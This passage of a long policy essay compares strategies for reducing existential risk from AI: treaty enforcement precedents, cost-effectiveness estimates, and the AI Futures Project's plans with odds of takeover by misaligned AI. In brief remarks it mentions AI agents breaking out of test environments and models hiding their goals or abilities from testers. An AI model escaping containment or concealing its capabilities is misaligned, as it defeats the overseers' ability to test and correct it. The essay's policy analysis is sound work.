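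An attack on data centres could have the same effect. Suppose a country has declared 95 per cent of its chips and hidden the rest. Bombing the declared sites would destroy most of its computing power, but it would also give the country a reason to expel the inspectors, who might otherwise have found the hidden 5 per cent. Under an agreement that freezes AI progress, those chips could be enough to exceed the limit.

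### Chemical weapons, germs and refrigerators

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger inspection rights than the IAEA, but it also depends on governments for enforcement. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. Inspectors then oversaw the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But Syria had not declared everything, and further attacks followed. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, but Russia used its seat on the Security Council to block harsher measures. Wasil adds that when the United States accused Russia itself of using chemical weapons in Ukraine in 2024, the OPCW opened no official investigation.

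The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its germ weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. No senior scientist defected from the programme until 1989. Whistleblowers may be similarly slow to expose a large secret AI project, because people in a closed country who know only part of the work may stay silent for years.

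The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these cases. It banned members from trading ozone-damaging chemicals with non-members, so countries that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. A fund helped poorer members replace the chemicals, and eventually every country joined. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

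The Montreal Protocol succeeded in large part because countries gained little by cheating. Chemical companies had found substitutes for most uses of CFCs, so a country could give them up and keep its refrigerators. Violations also left evidence in the atmosphere that scientists could measure from abroad. A country that gives up superintelligence has no comparable substitute for the military power it hopes to gain, and a secret training run leaves no such evidence in the atmosphere. The protocol is therefore better evidence that trade measures can persuade reluctant small countries to join than that they could stop a great power.

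### What the statistics show

Researchers have also compared large numbers of treaties, because a few famous cases can mislead. Hoffman and colleagues (2022), whose work Trager and colleagues used to support their trade restrictions, reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 best. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended, but those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to make the latter more effective.

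That is some evidence for backing an AI organisation's rules with real penalties. But most of the treaties reviewed had little in common with a ban on superintelligence, and governments may include enforcement mainly in agreements they already intend to keep.

This last problem is called a selection effect. Suppose a treaty against nuclear weapons changes nobody's behaviour, and that 90 of the 100 countries with no interest in the weapons join it, but only 5 of the 20 that want them do.

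| | Countries | Countries pursuing the bomb | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Non-members | 25 | 15 | 60% |

Selection effects can make a treaty look extremely effective when it has done nothing. They can also make a treaty look worse than it is, because governments often negotiate when a problem is already growing. The problem may then get worse after they sign, even if the treaty slows it down.

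Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), a study of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They estimated how willing each country was to make such commitments and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but it depends on how well the estimates captured what governments privately wanted.

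An AI treaty could still be useful even if the only countries that joined were already willing to hold back. In a stag hunt, where each country prefers to hold back as long as the others do, the treaty might prevent a race without changing what any country wants, because it would give each member a reason to trust the others. It would do much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where each country prefers to race whatever the others do.

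An organisation also has to keep working after its founders have left. Julia Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified international economic organisations by whether they were still doing their jobs. About 52 per cent were, 10 per cent were effectively dead, and the other 38 per cent were what Gray calls zombies, which kept operating but made little progress towards their goals. Organisations with capable staff and more independence from their members did better.

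In the earlier calculation, the pessimist gave the new organisation a 60 per cent chance of performing its function and the optimist gave it 80. Gray's figure is lower than both. But many of the organisations in the study were regional trade groups, and an agency whose members feared for their survival might get more money and attention. It would also need technical experts, though, and AI companies can pay them far more.

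### Is the nuclear comparison useful?

Supporters of an AI agency take encouragement from the nuclear record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW while it disarmed Syria, argue that the world can govern AI because it has governed global risks before. But a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, attributes the absence of nuclear disaster to luck as well as statecraft, and a new organisation cannot copy luck.

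In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Chatham House, 2023), Afina and Lewis accept that the IAEA has been very successful, with Iraq and North Korea as exceptions, but doubt that its model would suit AI. A nuclear bomb needs special materials such as plutonium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software, has countless civilian uses and is easy to copy. Governments also founded the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown the danger, while the evidence for an existential risk from AI was still hypothetical in 2023. Afina and Lewis would prefer a body modelled on the IPCC, along with approval rules like those for new medicines.

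The objection about materials is only partly right, because advanced chips are also scarce and physical, though inspectors would find their use harder to check. The point about evidence was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because AI agents have since broken out of test environments. That is still far from showing that AI could cause extinction.

Wasil draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same organisations. Inspectors give governments information that they would not otherwise trust, and countries often comply for decades before an agreement runs into trouble. An AI agreement that eventually collapsed might still succeed if it lasted long enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced systems safely, perhaps in a joint laboratory that had 10, 30 or 50 years to work.

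The comparison with the IAEA is weakest on whom the organisation inspects. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, and the IAEA's main job is to check that other countries don't build any. Those five could punish a violator because they were not the ones under suspicion. An AI agency would have to restrain the two leading powers, which Baruch attempted but the IAEA has never had to do. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. They had no independent enforcer and lasted only as long as both sides thought they were better off with them.

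Nuclear weapons and superintelligence also differ in how much failure the world can survive. North Korea's bomb was a serious defeat for the IAEA, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty remained valuable because most other countries continued to obey it. If one country built a superintelligence that nobody could control, compliance by all the others would make no difference.

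## How the strategy compares with other ways of reducing existential risk

An international AI safety organisation could fail in all these ways and still be the best use of a donor's money if the alternatives were worse. Those alternatives include safety research, a campaign for national laws, and work on pandemics or nuclear war.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and time do the most good, usually compare causes on three yardsticks. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much closer extra effort would bring a solution. Neglectedness is how little effort other people already make, which matters because the first people in a field can usually pick the most useful projects. Multiplying the three gives marginal impact, the difference that additional money or work makes, given what others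 will do anyway:

Risk removed per extra person = (risk removed per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more effort) × (% more effort per extra person)

Research on verification is unusually neglected. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, reports that barely 50 people in the world work on it, even on some optimistic counts. Suppose, for illustration, that five researchers are choosing between verification and technical alignment research.

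| | Verification | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| People already in the field | 50 | 2,000 |
| Extra effort from five more | 10% | 0.25% |
| Share of the problem they solve (0.2% per 1% more effort) | 2% | 0.05% |
| Risk removed by solving the whole problem | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| Risk removed by the five | 0.01 points | 0.0025 points |

The five should choose verification, even though solving alignment would do ten times as much good. They should choose alignment if extra effort there were more than four times as productive. A field can also be small for a good reason. Better ways to check an agreement will achieve little if governments never want one. The figure for scale should already include that possibility.

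### What else the money could buy

Technical alignment research scores very well on scale, because most other options only buy time for it. Researchers can also start without any government's permission. But nobody knows how much work remains. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that researchers can't count on finding and fixing each fault as it appears, because a model may hide its goals. He also expects developers to change how they build AI several times before superintelligence, and any of these changes could force researchers to redo earlier work.

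National regulation is easier to achieve than a treaty because only one government has to agree. The AI Futures Project has moved in this direction. In August 2026 it said that the United States might do well to regulate its own companies first and seek an international deal afterwards, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*. The group suggested four possible tools:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier AI
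- rules reserving perhaps 70 per cent of companies' computing for customers and 25 per cent for transparent safety work
- a ban on automating AI research with the newest models
- a limit on risk, which outside assessors would judge

American rules could slow China as well, because Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones and benefit when American methods leak. That effect would shrink as Chinese developers came to rely less on American work, and the rules might then slow only the United States.

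Improving safety practice inside companies involves persuading even fewer people. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes what careful companies could do if governments failed to stop the race. They would pause together, use their lead over less careful rivals for alignment research, and release superintelligence just before those rivals overtook them. Researchers would have very advanced AI to help them, but perhaps only two to six months to do the work. Alexander, a blogger who contributed to Plan A, calls this approach dangerous and recommends it only as a backup.

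A government could give those companies more time by extending its national lead, for example with export controls. The extra time reduces the risk only if somebody uses it to make AI safer. If the companies use it to race further ahead, they will build a more dangerous system and rival countries will feel more threatened.

Resilience means preparing society to withstand harm from AI, for example by fixing vulnerable software and producing vaccines more quickly. It helps whether or not anyone signs a treaty. Kokotajlo expects defenders to cope with most criminals and terrorists, because defenders will have more money and better AI. Biological weapons may be an exception, since one engineered pathogen could spread faster than people can protect themselves. Resilience would probably do little against a hostile superintelligence.

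### Pandemics and nuclear war

Many leading AI scientists signed a 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the statement while arguing that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. The statement gives no guidance on which of the three risks should receive additional funding first.

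In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. If a given sum could remove the same fraction of any of these risks, spending it on AI would do three times as much good as spending it on pandemics and a hundred times as much as spending it on nuclear war. But someone who put the risk from AI at 1 per cent and accepted Ord's other figures would rank pandemics first. Estimates of the risk from AI can vary widely, even when they come from the same expert. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calling 10 per cent over 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments, and saying on another occasion that the risk was above 50 per cent.

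The same amount of money probably would not reduce each risk by the same fraction. Work on pandemics has proven tools, including vaccines, disease surveillance and laboratory safety rules. It also saves lives in ordinary outbreaks, so a donor who was wrong about the risk of extinction would still have done some good. Nuclear diplomacy has a similar advantage, because it could help prevent a war that would kill hundreds of millions of people without coming close to causing extinction. An AI safety organisation would have fewer such side benefits, although shared incident reporting could help against ordinary cyberattacks.

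The risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics also overlap. Kokotajlo ranks another world war third among five dangers of building superintelligence, so a deal that slowed AI could also reduce the risk of nuclear war. Defences against pandemics would help against pathogens designed with AI.

### The AI Futures Project's ranking

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted plans by letter according to how much political will each would need. He later co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others. *AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternatives. In Plan B the United States sabotages China's AI programme and uses the extra lead for safety. In Plan C the leading company uses part of its own lead for safety, and a variant called C+ adds national regulation. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with at least 1 per cent of resources going to safety. Plan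 S is an indefinite halt.

Eli Lifland, another author, estimated how well most of these plans would turn out. In the table below, the last column gives the range of odds from five of the authors, and the second column gives the time from AI that automates programming to AI that could take over the world.

| Plan | Time between the two | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
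|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: national regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company slows down | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

According to Hamamoto, these are Lifland's median guesses across different ways of carrying out each plan, assuming work on the plan starts in early 2029. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. One reason is that researchers would do about a million years of safety work under Plan A, compared with 200 under Plan D, and would have 200,000 times as much computing power for it.

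Plan S has no scores. The authors doubt that a halt would last, but they say Plan S might still be better than Plan A and would be harder for regulators to get wrong because it is simple.

All five authors consider Plan D the most likely, so anyone working for a better plan is mostly trying to prevent Plan D. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of a great future by 0.32 points, compared with 0.10 points for moving it to Plan C. Campaigning for Plan A is therefore better unless the same effort would raise the chance of Plan C more than three times as much. It might, because Plan C needs one company to change course, while Plan A needs two rival governments to make a deal.

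The same people designed Plan A and scored its competitors, which is a reason for caution. The AI Futures Project also points out that nobody has publicly worked through the rival plans in nearly as much depth, so those plans may have unnoticed problems. Astral Codex Ten calls Plan A a floor, meaning a standard that other proposals should at least match. That is easier to defend than the claim that it is the best plan available.

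In 2025, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI compared four strategies: light regulation much like today's, an American national project to build advanced AI first, a world in which countries deter each other with threats of sabotage, and an international "off switch" that would let governments halt development. They preferred building the off switch and then halting development. Their main concerns were loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and lasting tyranny. An American national project might reduce misuse by keeping dangerous models in fewer hands, but the race to build them first would make war and loss of control more likely.

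### ControlAI's price for a ban

ControlAI is one of the few groups to have estimated what international action would cost. Miotti and colleagues estimate that $50 million a year would give it about a 10 per cent chance of securing a ban on superintelligence within the next few years, and $500 million a year about 30 per cent. An illustrative calculation could assume that it spends at either level for five years and that a ban would halve a 10 per cent existential risk.

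| Yearly budget | Chance of a ban | Total cost | Risk removed | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | $250 million | 0.5 points | $500 million |
| $50 million | 1% | $250 million | 0.05 points | $5 billion |
| $500 million | 30% | $2.5 billion | 1.5 points | $1.7 billion |

If ControlAI is right about its campaign's chance of success, $250 million would reduce existential risk by 0.5 percentage points. If the chance is really 1 per cent, the same money would reduce the risk by 0.05 points. A rival project that could reduce the risk by 0.1 points for $250 million would be a better choice than the campaign only if the campaign's chance of success were below 2 per cent.

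Even on ControlAI's own figures, returns diminish quickly. The larger budget costs $2.25 billion more than the smaller one and removes one more percentage point of risk, which is four and a half times the cost per point of the first half-point. The first $50 million a year may also add less than 10 percentage points to the chance of success, because the campaign already exists. If it had a 2 per cent chance on its present budget, the new money would add only eight points.

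ControlAI has much better evidence that it can reach the public and Congress than that reaching them would lead to a treaty. It would spend about $16 million a year on advertising. Even on a cautious estimate, the American share of that would be enough to show its message to a tenth of American adults about 30 times each. It would also hire about 18 people to brief Congress. Over five months, with one person for most of that time, it met 18 members. At that rate, 18 people would need eight or nine months to meet all 535, though ControlAI thinks they could do it in three to six. It can measure the advertising's reach and count the briefings as the campaign proceeds. There is no comparable record of how often briefings and advertisements lead to a treaty between rival powers.

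The estimate also comes from a group seeking funds. The essay ends by inviting large donors to get in touch, including individuals considering giving $100,000 or more. This doesn't make the estimate dishonest, and Miotti and colleagues call success at $50 million a long shot. But people who devote their careers to a campaign tend to be the ones who think it can succeed.

One online reader of the plan thought ControlAI was enormously overestimating its chances, and asked whether its staff had a forecasting record that would justify trusting them. Another was impressed by how many policymakers the small team had reached, but thought at least 90 per cent of its growth should be in the United States, whereas ControlAI wants to expand across the G7. That reader has a strong point, since no effective limit on superintelligence can leave out the United States. The same reader asked how well the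 third, fourth and fifth hires would do at getting meetings, because the first ones presumably approached the most receptive politicians.

Miotti and colleagues argue that their campaign can be cheap because few people have a reason to oppose it. Campaigns over abortion cost about $400 million in the United States in 2024, and an earlier Californian ballot measure on gig workers cost about $220 million. Those campaigns were expensive because each side was trying to outspend the other, whereas almost nobody wants to die. But people can oppose a ban without wanting to die, if they think superintelligence is safe or a long way off. A ban would also stop AI companies from building the product they most want to build, and they can afford a lot of lobbying.

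Comparing the campaign with ordinary charity isn't very informative. With 8 billion people alive, reducing extinction risk by 0.05 percentage points saves 4 million lives on average, at about $60 a life. The best global health charities need several thousand dollars to save one. By that standard, nearly any project with a slight chance of preventing extinction looks cost-effective, including many that contradict each other.

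A slight chance of making things worse matters just as much. If the campaign added 0.3 points of risk, as in the earlier example, it would do more harm than good unless its chance of success was above 6 per cent. One reader objected on similar grounds to the view that the plan was worth a shot, because that reasoning suits a gamble with little to lose better than one that could do great harm.

### When the options help each other

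Some of these options work better together. Suppose the existential risk is 10 per cent, and that safety research or a long delay would cut it to 9 per cent alone, but both together would cut it to 5 per cent because researchers would have time to finish. Research would then remove one percentage point without a delay and four with one. People who fund alignment research and diplomats who negotiate a delay should therefore care about each other's work.

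Verification research helps almost every kind of agreement, including Plan A, the conditional treaty and a full halt. A national regulator could also use the tools it produces to check its own companies. Better verification could make an agreement less restrictive. Fist and colleagues warn that without it, an attempt to "pace" AI development could become a pause, because governments could not permit safe work while ruling out dangerous work.

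Evidence of danger is also useful to nearly everyone. If researchers caught a model deliberately hiding its abilities, its developer could improve its tests, a national regulator could tighten its rules, and negotiators would have concrete evidence to show their counterparts. But the same evidence could persuade a military planner that AI is powerful enough to be worth racing to build, so it matters whether the finding shows that a system is uncontrollable or only that it is capable.

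### When they compete

The sharpest conflict is between keeping a national lead and building trust. Export controls and sabotage may give American companies time, but they also give China reason to think that any agreement is meant to keep it behind. Fist and colleagues want American intelligence agencies to learn much more about Chinese AI companies, partly to find out whether China is keeping its commitments. Better intelligence would make some agreements easier to check, but China would probably see the spying as preparation for sabotage.

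Plan B has an extreme version of this problem. Those who drew it up think a well-executed Plan B might buy more time than Plan C, but they worry that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. That would combine the dangers of a race with those of an early conflict.

Campaigners for a pause can also damage the backup plan of having a careful company in the lead. Alexander uses "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") to mean the view that careful companies should stop work whatever their rivals do, and that worried employees should resign. Alexander supports trying for a global pause, but thinks some people would give up the chance of having a careful company in the lead for a tiny increase, or none, in the chance of a pause.

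Lifland's figures can be used to estimate how large that gain would have to be. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful company shuts down in protest, and that the chance of Plan A rises from 10 to 11 per cent, the chance of Plan C falls from 20 to 15 per cent, and the chance of Plan D rises to make up the difference. The chance of a great future would then fall by about 0.2 points. The protest would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of Plan A by more than about 1.6 points. It could do so if giving up billions of dollars convinced governments that the company meant what it said. Warnings from people who keep building AI may not convince them.

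Political attention is limited too. A senator who has fought for a law on reporting AI incidents may have little influence left for a treaty. But the senator's staff may learn enough from working on the law to draft the treaty.

### A portfolio of low-regret policies

One response to all this uncertainty is to choose policies that would be worth having in many different futures. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, took this approach in August 2026, after AI company employees had called on governments to pace frontier development. They were unsure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the costs, so they looked for steps that would be sensible either way. They set five criteria. A policy should:

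- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse

The resulting 23 recommendations cover transparency, government expertise, risk management, verification, resilience, competition with China and diplomacy. One is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Another is to form a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists to develop verification technology. The recommendations also include support for laws that would protect whistleblowers and require companies to report serious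 incidents, including those involving models they use only internally.

The list is a good way to prepare for an international organisation, because expert officials, incident reports and working instruments would all make a later agreement easier. But it includes both a longer American lead and diplomacy, which could conflict. Fist and colleagues consider the two compatible because they see a lead as a source of time and bargaining power. They are compatible if the United States is willing to trade some of its lead for an agreement and China believes that it is.

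The third criterion also excludes a ban from the start, because a ban would be very expensive if the danger proved unlikely. A low-regret list therefore does little to help decide whether a ban is worth its cost. People who think the AI race will probably kill everyone would greatly regret settling for 23 inexpensive measures.

A mixed approach suits a government or a very large foundation better than a small donor. Someone with $100,000 can give it all to the best project, but $2.5 billion would exhaust the opportunities there. By ControlAI's figures, the first $250 million would reduce risk by 0.5 percentage points and the remaining $2.25 billion would reduce it by one more, so the donor should spend the $2.25 billion elsewhere if it could reduce risk by more than one point there. ControlAI seems to agree, since Miotti and colleagues say they would like to fund groups with different approaches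 if they had $500 million a year.

### Why informed people still disagree

People disagree about which strategy is best partly because they have different forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive. Suppose a treaty takes eight years and a change in company practice takes one. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent a year, the treaty has a 17 per cent chance of being in time and the change in company practice has an 80 per cent chance. If the chance of disaster is 2 per cent a year, the figures are 85 and 98 per cent. Someone who expects the higher risk therefore has much more reason to favour fast measures.

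Many people with short timelines campaign for a treaty anyway, because they think the fast measures are too weak. The AI Futures Project expects companies to build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, and still recommends the slowest and hardest plan in its table. It does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone.

The difficulty of alignment matters at least as much. Plan A's authors disagree widely about Plan C, in which the leading company slows down for a short time. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI under Plan C at roughly 70 per cent, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about half, and Greenblatt at about 20 per cent. Under Plan A, individual estimates range from 19 to 30 per cent. Moving from Plan C to Plan A would therefore cut the risk of takeover by at least 40 percentage points by Kokotajlo's estimates,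 but by at most one point by Greenblatt's. The estimates come from different parts of the project, however, and may not be strictly comparable.

Greenblatt nevertheless calls Plan A the best plan anyone has written up. It also addresses dangers other than AI takeover. Someone who expects a company to keep control of its AI still has reason to worry about how the company, or a president, would use it.

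Nate Soares of MIRI thinks alignment is harder than any of Plan A's authors assume. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to the plan, Soares predicts that people who use AI to help with alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. Soares therefore doubts that the plan would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that would persuade leaders to switch to a complete halt. On this view, extra alignment research during a slowdown is worth much less than a way to make a halt last.

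According to the same survey, anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon should reject Plan A. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the plan implausible, describes a gulf between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and those who, like him, don't. Incident reporting and pandemic defences would probably be more useful to the second group, because they help even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.
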